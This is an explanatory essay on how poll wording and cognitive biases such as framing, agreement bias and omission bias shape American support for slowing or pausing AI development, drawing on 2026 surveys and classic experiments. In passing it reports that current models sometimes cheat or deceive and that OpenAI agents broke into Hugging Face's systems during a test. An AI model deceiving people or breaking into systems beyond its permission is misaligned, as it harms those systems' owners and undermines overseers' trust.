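# Psychological biases that shape public support for slowing AI development

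## What slowing AI means, and when a preference counts as biased

A slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) is any deliberate policy that makes AI development slower than it would otherwise be. In the United States, 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A slowdown also has powerful opponents, including President Donald Trump. Psychologists have documented systematic errors in how people judge risk, change and responsibility, some of which could raise or lower support for a slowdown. To find out whether they do, we need to know which policy a person has in mind and what would make a preference mistaken.

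### Four policies under one name

The mildest kind of slowdown lets companies keep training models but adds rules that make each step take longer. A government might require a company to assess the risks of each new model, let outside testers examine it, or wait some weeks before using it for further research.

A fixed-term pause halts some kinds of work until a set date, and it can expire whether or not anyone has learned anything by then. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

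If the pause lasts until developers show that their systems are safe, its length depends almost entirely on who judges the evidence and how strictly. A lenient judge might end it within weeks, but one who demanded proof might never end it, which would effectively make it a ban. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something close to this kind of pause in November 2026. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold.

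A ban on AI smarter than humans forbids only one kind of system. The main example is the Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, for which the AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. They want to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. These conditions make the statement resemble a pause until safety is shown, but it is narrower than most pauses because it would still let a company improve software that reads X-rays.

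A person can want superintelligence banned but all other AI developed as fast as possible. Another can favour heavy regulation but oppose any kind of pause. Both may well say yes if a pollster asks whether they would "slow AI down". The word "superintelligence" has also become ambiguous. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI of any kind, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). A respondent who has adopted the official term could think a question about banning superintelligence is about banning all AI.

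### The dispute from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 letter did not bring about a pause. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, but Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who did, and no AI company leader had signed the Superintelligence Statement as of October 2025.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, saw little sense in a pause in 2023. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones, and compares the attempt to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks that today's models, which act on their own and sometimes cheat or deceive, are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. By this argument, the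 value of a delay depends on what researchers can do with it, so a person can oppose a slowdown in 2023 and demand one in 2026 without being inconsistent.

Attitudes inside the AI companies had shifted by the summer of 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers argued that no company or country can slow things down alone. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not ask for a stop or a pause, so someone could sign the statement and still oppose every slowdown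 currently proposed.

Amodei asked for more in September, after two developments changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments to the extent that compliance can be verified. In November he proposed principles for a law, which Stanton (2026) lists in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*: risk assessments, mandatory testing with a government power to block dangerous training or releases, embedded outside evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself without human involvement, and some control over how fast capabilities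 advance across the industry. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. VandeHei and Allen describe his 60- to 90-day wait as a "pause". Both usages are defensible. The wait would halt one use of one model while other research went on, whereas a general pause would halt the training of new models. A single poll question about "a pause" would therefore be a poor way to classify Amodei's view, since he proposed the wait but opposes a general pause.

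President Trump's objection is about China. When asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In early October he also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Amodei shares part of the worry, and would pair limits at home with tighter controls on selling chips to China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, argues separately that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of regulation and small ones cannot. By the start of December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, no new law had followed.

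Much of the debate over slowing AI is about facts, such as whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down and whether researchers would use the extra time well. The rest is about how much risk is worth taking for how much benefit, and for whom. People can reason well and still disagree about all of these questions.

### What makes a preference biased

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) reviews biases that might distort thinking about AI. It adopts a definition on which a cognitive bias reliably produces representations "systematically distorted compared to some aspect of objective reality". A thousand people guessing the height of a tower would show a bias in this sense if nearly all of them guessed too low, but not if their errors cancelled out.

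This definition works for beliefs, because we can compare people's estimates of how many deaths a disease causes each year with official death records. It does not work for the view that AI should slow down, because there is no record of the correct pace of AI development. Preferences need a wider definition, in which a cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard of good reasoning. A critic who calls a preference biased but cannot name the standard has only expressed disagreement with it. Researchers who study public opinion mainly use three standards, which differ in how much they assume.

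Consistency is the standard for judging bias that assumes the least, because applying it doesn't require knowing which option is better. People should choose the same way when the same options are described differently. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic test of this in 1981, using an example unrelated to AI. They asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group could accept 400 deaths for certain or take a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% chose the certain option, although it was the same as before, with 200 survivors and 400 deaths. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how the same choice is described.

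A preference that changes with the wording shows bias only if the two descriptions are equivalent. David Mandel showed in 2014 that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and that the framing effect disappeared when the wording made clear that the numbers were exact. "Companies must wait 90 days" and "companies may go ahead after 90 days" describe the same rule, so supporting only one of them is inconsistent. But a person can support only one of "regulate AI" and "pause AI" without contradicting herself, because they are different policies.

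A stricter standard is that a judgement should change when much more is at stake. In a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. For AI, the test would be whether support for a pause changes when the stated risk of catastrophe rises from one in a thousand to one in ten, or when the pause would delay new medicines by ten years instead of one. Not everyone accepts this standard. Someone who believes that no company has the right to endanger people without their consent may, on principle, hold the same view at either level of risk.

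Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. This standard is the most exact of the three, but it requires a record of many similar events. We can use it to test whether people misjudge the risk of car accidents or cyberattacks, but there is no record of how often superintelligent AI escapes human control. For a catastrophe that has never happened, we can at best check calibration indirectly, by looking at people's record on other questions.

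Even the direction of an error can be hard to predict. Davies and Roy-Stang discuss the availability heuristic, the habit of judging by whatever comes easily to mind. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may rate AI as more dangerous. But the same habit may lead people to underrate the chance of human extinction, because nobody can remember one. The review presents both effects as predictions and proposes experiments to test whether they hold for AI.

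Biased reasoning can also lead to a correct conclusion. Suppose a woman sees her neighbour's house burn down, and for months afterwards she estimates the chance of a fire in her own house at one in ten a year. The true figure is one in 400, so her estimate is badly calibrated. She buys fire insurance, which is the right decision even at the true risk, because the policy is cheap and she could not afford to rebuild. The bias explains why she bought it when she did, but whether she was right to buy it depends on the price of the policy and the real risk of fire. The same applies to a voter who wants AI slowed down because of a film, or who opposes slowing it because a slogan about China frightened him.

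### Survey experiments and effect sizes

An ordinary poll cannot separate the effect of its wording from everything else that shaped people's answers. A survey experiment can isolate that effect because researchers randomly give respondents different wordings or different information. Suppose 1,000 people read that companies "must wait 90 days" and another 1,000 read that they "may go ahead after 90 days". Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other support the rule, the wording almost certainly made the difference. With groups of this size, a gap of less than about four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

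The meaning of such a gap depends on what the researchers varied. If they changed only the description, the gap is evidence of inconsistency. If they gave one group new facts, such as experts' estimates of the risk, the gap may only show that people learned something. Neither kind of experiment shows which group has the better view of AI.

Researchers often ask for answers on a scale, and then report the gap as an effect size, written *d*. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. (A close relative, *g*, includes a correction for small samples and reads the same way.) If support on a seven-point scale averages 4.72 in one group and 4.00 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.6 in both, then

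*d* = (4.72 − 4.00) / 1.6 = 0.45.

As a rough convention, the statistician Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the answers in two groups follow bell curves of the same shape, with averages 0.45 standard deviations apart, the curves share about 82% of their area. Most people in one group therefore have a counterpart in the other with much the same opinion. A person picked at random from the higher group will give a higher answer than a person picked at random from the lower group about 62% of the time.

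A shift of 0.45 standard deviations helps only a little in guessing what any one person thinks, but it can decide a vote. Suppose that people vote for a pause if their support is above a certain point, and that exactly half of the lower group is above it. After a shift of that size, about 67% would vote for the pause, turning a tied referendum into a two-to-one victory.

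## What polls on slowing AI measure, and how the options offered change the answer

Most polls on slowing AI ask what people think of the pace of AI development, without naming a policy. A few ask about a particular policy, and their results depend on the alternative offered. In a June 2026 survey, a temporary ban on more powerful AI won by 63% to 17% in one question and lost by 66% to 21% in the next. Either many respondents contradicted themselves, or they preferred an option that only the second question offered.

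### Is AI moving too fast?

The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. It surveyed 2,140 adults online and by telephone between 24 and 28 September 2026 (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). NORC chooses its panel members at random, whereas many online pollsters, including YouGov, question people who have signed up to take surveys.

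Three other national polls from 2026 covered the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February. YouGov conducted the other two for *The Economist*. In the Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 9 to 11 May, YouGov asked 1,549 adult citizens, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" They could answer that it was moving too fast, at the right pace or too slowly. In the Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 29 May to 1 June, YouGov asked 1,604 people, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and added "don't know" to the possible answers. None of the organisations behind these polls campaigns for or against a slowdown.

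| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% | 65% |

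In all four polls, a large majority said "too fast", and almost nobody wants AI to speed up. But people can say "too fast" for very different reasons. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota who imagines driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night, and to a science teacher in Utah who is frustrated that the president will not regulate AI companies. A rule that made companies wait 90 days before using a new model for research might please the teacher, but it would do little for the driver, whose job depends on how quickly trucking companies buy trucks that already work.

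A person can also think AI is advancing too fast and still oppose any law to slow it, perhaps because she distrusts the government more than the companies. And "too fast" is easy to confuse with "faster than I expected". In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), a slight majority said AI was advancing faster than they had expected, which someone delighted with AI could also say.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, came closer to asking about policy. Its headline result was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. It also found optimism about scientific advances and concern about jobs. People who hold both views have a reason to prefer a slowdown to a stop, since a stop would mean giving up those advances.

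### Why 71%, 65% and 64% are not a decline

Someone who treated the two YouGov polls and the AP-NORC poll as one trend could conclude that the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast fell from 71% in early May to 65% three weeks later and 64% by September. The six-point drop between the YouGov polls is larger than chance would usually produce. Each has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, so the margin for the difference between them is about five points.

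The "don't know" option most likely explains the difference. In early May, people without an opinion had to choose one of the three substantive answers or skip the question. In late May, 12% of respondents chose "don't know". Among the rest, 74% said AI was moving too fast, slightly above the 71% of three weeks earlier. YouGov (2026) described its early May question as "similar" and did not call the change a trend.

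Among Republicans, 68% said AI was moving too fast in early May, according to YouGov (2026), and 66% did in late May. In AP-NORC's September poll, 54% did. The figures for Democrats were 77%, 71% and 76%. President Trump had spoken out against slowing AI shortly before the September poll, and Republicans may have followed him. But AP-NORC also drew its sample differently and asked about AI technology in the United States, which could remind some people of competition with other countries. Nobody can tell from these three polls how much of the 12-point drop among Republicans came from Trump and how much from the change of pollster and question.

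Measuring a trend requires asking the same question in the same way of the same kind of sample. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports some trends of this kind. The share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Even a real trend can mislead if it starts at a convenient moment. In the survey that Gallup (2026) runs with Bentley University, the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, which looks like a backlash only if the 2023 figure is left out.

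### The ban that won and then lost

The AI Policy Institute polls Americans about AI and advocates caution in developing it. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people join by choice, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions. Three questions began "Which approach to AI regulation would you prefer?" and each offered two of the following three policies.

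- *No regulation.* Developers would face no additional rules, and users alone would be responsible for illegal activity.
- *Regulatory guardrails.* Companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. These would have to address extreme risks, including the use of AI to make biological weapons and AI "evading human control".
- *Ban.* Building systems more powerful than today's would be "illegal for the time being", until further research had proved that they would be safe.

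The ban has no end date but would end once safety is shown, so one could equally call it a pause.

| Pair offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The same people appear to have answered all three questions, since the toplines mark questions that went to only part of the sample and these have no such mark. In the sample, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over guardrails. Even if everyone in the second group was also in the first, that leaves 42% whose support for the ban depended on the alternative: they chose it over no regulation but not over guardrails. Apart from rounding, 42% is the minimum, and the true share may be higher.

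Some of that 42% may have moved to "not sure". But 63% chose the ban in one question and 66% chose guardrails over it in the other, which adds up to 129%, so at least 29% of the sample must have done both. Support for the ban fell in every political group, from 73% to 26% among Democrats, from 60% to 19% among independents and from 56% to 18% among Republicans.

This is not necessarily a framing effect, because the institute kept the wording of the ban but changed the alternative between the two questions. A respondent could prefer the ban to one alternative but not to the other without being inconsistent, just as a commuter can prefer the bus to walking and the train to the bus.

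People with consistent preferences could have produced all three results at once. With unsure respondents excluded, guardrails beat no regulation by 91 to 9, the ban beats no regulation by 79 to 21, and guardrails beat the ban by 76 to 24. The following hundred imaginary voters, each with a fixed ranking of the three policies, would give exactly those results.

| Ranking, best first | Voters | Guardrails or none? | Ban or none? | Ban or guardrails? |
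|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, ban, none | 55 | Guardrails | Ban | Guardrails |
| Ban, guardrails, none | 24 | Guardrails | Ban | Ban |
| Guardrails, none, ban | 12 | Guardrails | None | Guardrails |
| None, guardrails, ban | 9 | None | None | Guardrails |

Nobody in this population ranks guardrails last, which makes sense if people see the three policies as a scale from loose to strict with guardrails in the middle. The largest group wants binding rules but would accept a ban if the only alternative were no rules. These hundred voters show that consistent preferences can explain the results, but we can't tell whether the real respondents were consistent because the toplines give only the totals for each question, not each person's combination of answers.

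In a simple experiment, the institute could offer all three policies at once to a random half of its sample and pairs of them to the other half. If the hundred voters represent the public well, about 67% of those with a view would choose guardrails, 24% the ban and 9% no regulation. A much larger share for guardrails would suggest the compromise effect, a known inconsistency in people's choices. Itamar Simonson showed in 1989 that shoppers are more likely to choose a product when it sits between two more extreme ones, even though the product is no better.

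In its report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute (2026) interprets the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". This seems right for most of the ban's supporters, but it doesn't account for the 21% of likely voters who preferred the ban even to guardrails.

### What the three options leave out

Voters may reject a ban less firmly than 66% to 21% suggests, because the guardrails option describes rules that work. Models "would have to" contain protections that stop them from evading human control, and a respondent who believes this has little reason to want a ban as well. But nobody knows how to guarantee such protection for AI more capable than people. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, found that half of Americans expect developers to build expert-level AI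 with minimal safeguards. Someone who expects this might choose guardrails when a poll describes them as effective, but vote for a ban if she thought the actual rules would be weak.

The no-regulation option had the opposite problem, because respondents read that developers would escape responsibility but read nothing about what an unregulated industry might invent. The institute's report describes its central questions as putting regulation to voters "with the counterargument attached". The toplines show that many of the other questions did include critics' fears of red tape or slower innovation, but the three about guardrails, the ban and no regulation contain no such argument. The wording probably made the no-regulation option less popular than it would be after a real campaign, and it may have helped the ban in the one contest that the ban won.

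It is hard to estimate how much arguments would change the answer, because no version of the same question included them. Two related questions that differed in both arguments and format got similar answers, which suggests the effect is modest. When the institute described a formal safety review for advanced models and gave both sides' arguments, 65% supported the review and 19% opposed it. When it asked people to choose between a formal safety review and "light-touch oversight", 68% chose the review and 20% chose light-touch oversight.

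The label could matter too. Many people dislike the word "ban", and the institute could have called the same policy a pause until safety is shown. Showing each label to a random half of the respondents, with the same description, would measure a framing effect in the strict sense. The AI Policy Institute describes eight "framings" in which support for federal oversight ranges from 59% to 78%. But those questions cover different policies, set against different alternatives, so the 19-point range mixes the effect of wording with real differences in what people want.

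Other surveys combine two policies in one option. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of adults supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI. A person who wants strict regulation but does not care about speed has to accept or reject both. The June results suggest there are many such people, since most voters preferred regulating the companies to stopping them. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll with a similar problem. Eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China, but careful development need not be slower.

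### The same experiment with data centres

The AI Policy Institute also asked about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Two questions used the same description of a ban on new data centres in the respondent's community but offered different alternatives. When the alternative was to allow data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was to allow them with guardrails on the AI inside, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose to allow them.

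By the same arithmetic, at least 19% of respondents chose the local ban only when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules. Support for the ban fell by similar amounts among Democrats, Republicans and independents, at 18 to 20 points. The local ban kept two-thirds of its support when guardrails became available, compared with only one-third for the ban on more powerful AI.

What the guardrails covered may explain this. They addressed safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for displaced workers, but not electricity bills, water or noise. Someone who opposes a data centre because they expect a higher power bill has no reason to change their answer when offered a rule about biological weapons. This is consistent with people responding to what a policy would do, and is some evidence against the idea that any reassuring wording will win them over.

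A question that names no alternative leaves people to imagine one. In the late May Economist/YouGov poll, 60% opposed a new data centre in their community and 24% supported it, when the question didn't mention rules. The AI Policy Institute got similar figures, 57% and 21%, when it specified that there would be no AI-specific rules, and very different ones when it specified guardrails. Respondents to the YouGov question may have assumed that there would be no guardrails. Likewise, when a question about a pause or a ban names no alternative, people who answer "support" may be comparing the policy with an industry that they think nobody controls.

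### Agreement bias

Some of the highest figures in the debate come from agree-or-disagree statements. In the June survey, 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed (8% disagreed) that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. The second statement is close to a pause until safety is shown, yet only 21% of the same voters chose the ban over guardrails.

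Part of the gap exists because the questions differed in content. Smarter-than-human AI is a narrower category than everything more powerful than today's systems, and the guardrails option included a promise of human control, so a voter could both agree with the statement and choose guardrails. Another part may come from agreement bias (also called acquiescence), the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Agreeing is polite and takes less effort than thinking of an objection.

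In the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured people's tendency to agree with a survey statement regardless of its content. They asked one random group whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and 60% agreed. They asked another random group whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and 57% agreed. The two statements contradict each other and the groups were alike on average, so at least 60 + 57 − 100 = 17% of people must have been ready to agree with either one.

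If agreement bias were as strong for AI, it could not account for the 82%, since a clear majority would remain even after subtracting 20 points. But it could make a narrow majority look overwhelming, and a politician who had seen only the larger figure would underestimate the opposition. We cannot infer the size of the bias for AI from Schuman and Presser's result, because people may hold firmer or weaker views on AI than they did on the causes of crime. The institute also made the mistake of combining two claims in one statement, which said that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. Although 84% agreed, a voter who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to look into it had no accurate answer.

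The bias raises agreement with whatever statement a poll presents, including statements favourable to AI. In late May, YouGov asked people whether they agreed with five statements adapted from public figures, without naming the speakers. When told that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can imagine today, a statement adapted from Google's head, Sundar Pichai, 65% agreed. Another statement, from Sam Altman of OpenAI, compared AI's effect on jobs with that of earlier tools that let people achieve more, and 54% agreed. Yet in the same poll, only 17% expected AI to have a mostly or entirely positive effect on the American economy, while 41% expected a mostly or entirely negative one.

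Those answers can be reconciled, since AI might do astonishing things and still hurt the economy. But some people probably agreed without much thought. Respondents didn't accept every claim, though. Only 22% agreed with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on earth will die, and 50% disagreed.

Pollsters can correct for agreement bias by asking the question in both directions. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies how people regard AI, did this in its national survey by asking about both support for and opposition to slowing AI. As an invented example, suppose 75% of one random group agree with "I support slowing down AI development" and 45% of another agree with "I oppose slowing down AI development". The first version puts support at 75% and the second at 55%, because 55% declined to oppose it. If agreement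 bias is equally strong in both versions, it added ten points to the first figure and took ten from the second, so the best estimate of support is 65%. In 2023, 63% of the institute's respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, but that was before people learned most of what they now know about AI.

Two polls from 2023 give a rough idea of how much milder changes in wording can affect support. In April, weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its letter, YouGov asked Americans several versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and found 58% to 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, then asked about a pause in terms it considered more neutral and found 51% in favour and 25% opposed.

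The lower figure may partly reflect the wording, the sample and the answers offered, since a fifth of Rethink Priorities' respondents placed themselves in the middle. These polls are too old to be much of a guide to support for a pause in late 2026. The difference of seven to ten points is much smaller than the 42-point fall in support for the ban in June 2026, when the AI Policy Institute replaced the alternative to it.

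### Opinions made up on the spot

Polls also record opinions from people who had none before the pollster asked. George Bishop and colleagues showed this in 1980 by asking people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975". About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the researchers began by asking whether they had one.

People who answer in this way are usually drawing on thoughts they already have rather than guessing at random. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people have many half-formed and partly conflicting thoughts about an issue, and answer a survey question by averaging the few that come to mind. Someone might think that AI helps her son with his homework, that it could take her job, and that the companies behind it are too rich. If the previous question was about layoffs, she is likely to think of her job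 first. Her answer is sincere, but it could be different a week later, after a different question.

Several figures suggest that part of the public answers questions about AI this way. In the late May Economist/YouGov poll, 38% expected AI to have little or no impact on their own lives, though only 12% had no view on whether it was advancing too quickly. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 27% volunteered that they had never used AI tools. Their opinions may still be well founded, just as people can have good reasons to worry about nuclear weapons without having handled one. But the figures suggest that many of them have spent little time comparing a pause with mandatory testing, which few have had any occasion to do.

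The share of people who say they have no view depends on the question. It was 12% for the pace of AI, 28% for the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone and, in the June survey, 19% for the choice between a ban and no regulation. If a poll doesn't let these people say they have no view, their answers can't be distinguished from everyone else's. Comparing the two YouGov polls in May suggests that about half of them will then choose "too fast", a smaller share than among people who have an opinion. Forcing an answer therefore raises the headline figure, in this case from 65% to 71%, but makes opinion look slightly less lopsided. Because the polls used separate samples, that change in lopsidedness could easily be chance.

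Question order is a bigger concern in the AI Policy Institute's survey. If the institute asked its questions in the order the toplines list them, respondents had already read about cyberattacks, biological weapons and the risk of losing control of AI by the time they chose between a ban and no regulation. This would hardly affect people with settled views, but it would make strict policies more attractive to people who answer from whatever comes to mind, and the 63% support for the ban would be higher than if the question were asked on its own. Asking a random half of the sample the three questions first would test this.

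In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) described three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, that tested whether reading about AI changes what people think of it. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of harm today (such as biased decisions), or as a source of benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants much more than catastrophic risks did in every condition.

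A short exposure to one-sided news can change opinion about the risk that most people have thought about least, while their more familiar worries remain. This would be expected if people partly form their opinions on catastrophic AI when asked, though participants may also have learned something from the headlines. Greater concern also doesn't translate directly into support for a pause, since a reader who has become more afraid of a catastrophe may want a ban, stronger guardrails, or her own country to build the most powerful systems first.

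## Omission bias: harm by action judged worse than harm by inaction

Any decision about the pace of AI could lead to deaths. Someone might use AI systems to make a biological weapon if companies carry on, but patients might wait longer for medicines that AI would have helped to find if a government stops them. Many people weighing such a choice consider both the number of deaths and whether they follow from something a person did or failed to do. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Psychologists have studied it mostly through vaccines, medical treatments and petty wrongdoing. None of the experiments below concerned AI, so applying them to a slowdown is an inference.

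### A vaccine safer than the flu

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that kills 10 in every 10,000 children under three. A vaccine gives complete protection, but its side effects can kill. Subjects saw a list of possible death rates among vaccinated children, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, and ticked every rate at which they would vaccinate their own one-year-old. They also ticked the rates at which they would support a law requiring vaccination.

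Someone who wants as few children as possible to die should tick every rate up to 9 and be indifferent at 10. The highest rate subjects accepted averaged 5.458 for their own child and 5.750 for the law, a difference that could easily be chance. The average subject would therefore refuse a vaccine that killed 7 children in 10,000 and leave the child with a risk of 10 in 10,000.

About twenty people took part in this experiment, and their answers varied widely around the average. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that in one of the 1990 experiments, most subjects stopped well below 9. These reluctant subjects accepted about 5 deaths from the vaccine on average, and some accepted none. Yet Ritov and Baron wrote in the 1990 paper that most of their subjects showed no bias. These statements can both be true if the experiments gave different results, but 5.5 should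 not be taken as the typical answer.

Subjects cared about the cause of death as well as the number of deaths. In another version of the story, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so some vaccinated children still died of flu. Subjects now accepted a death rate of 7.125 for their own child, although the same rate means the same number of deaths in either version.

Missing information made people more cautious. When subjects read that 100 children in every 10,000 were susceptible to the side effects, and that no available test could show which, they accepted only 4.350. When subjects were also told that susceptibility came from a high level of a certain chemical in the body, which also could not be tested for, they accepted 3.208. This added detail did not change the child's overall risk.

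Ritov and Baron accept that people usually have good reason to judge acts more harshly. Someone who fails to prevent harm often didn't know about it, and someone who causes harm more often meant to. They call the reluctance to vaccinate a bias because neither reason applies there. Suppose you must either kill five people or let ten die, and chance decides who they are. Everyone is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act.

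This standard assumes more than that people should be consistent. A woman who believes on reflection that killing is worse than letting die does not contradict herself when she refuses the vaccine, and philosophers such as Frances Kamm have defended the distinction. Ritov and Baron reply that such defences rely on intuitions about particular cases, and the soundness of those intuitions is what is in dispute. Their own argument is strongest for the vaccine, where the same child faces both risks, and weaker when the two options endanger different people.

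### Blame for acts and omissions

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) studied how people judge someone else's behaviour. They gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player who is about to play the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which Lendl is allergic. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing. In both, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins the match.

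Of the 57 students, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated an omission as worse than an act. In a second story, a witness either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and an innocent driver is fined. For this story, 39 students judged the silence less harshly than the lie, and none judged it more harshly.

In another experiment, Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to rate two options for a patient with an infection. Without treatment, the patient had a 20% chance of permanent brain damage. The treatment removed that danger but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In 13% of comparisons, subjects preferred to do nothing, even though it was more dangerous. When the researchers swapped the two risks, subjects preferred the more dangerous treatment in only 2% of comparisons. So some people will accept extra risk to avoid acting, but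 far more people judge John's advice to be worse than his silence.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans recruited online. The original students had read the endings side by side, which might have prompted them to look for a difference. Jamison and colleagues showed each participant only one ending of each story. Participants who read about the act still rated it more immoral than the others rated the omission (*d* = 0.45 for the tennis player and 0.47 for the witness), and they awarded the victim more money (*d* = 0.53 and 0.40).

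They also thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more (*d* = 0.28 and 0.58). This makes it harder to call the whole effect a bias, because it is reasonable to blame someone more for intending more harm. Spranca and colleagues had tried to rule this out in a follow-up in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of the 33 subjects who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still judged the recommendation worse and none judged it better. The asymmetry is clear, but under a third of these subjects showed it.

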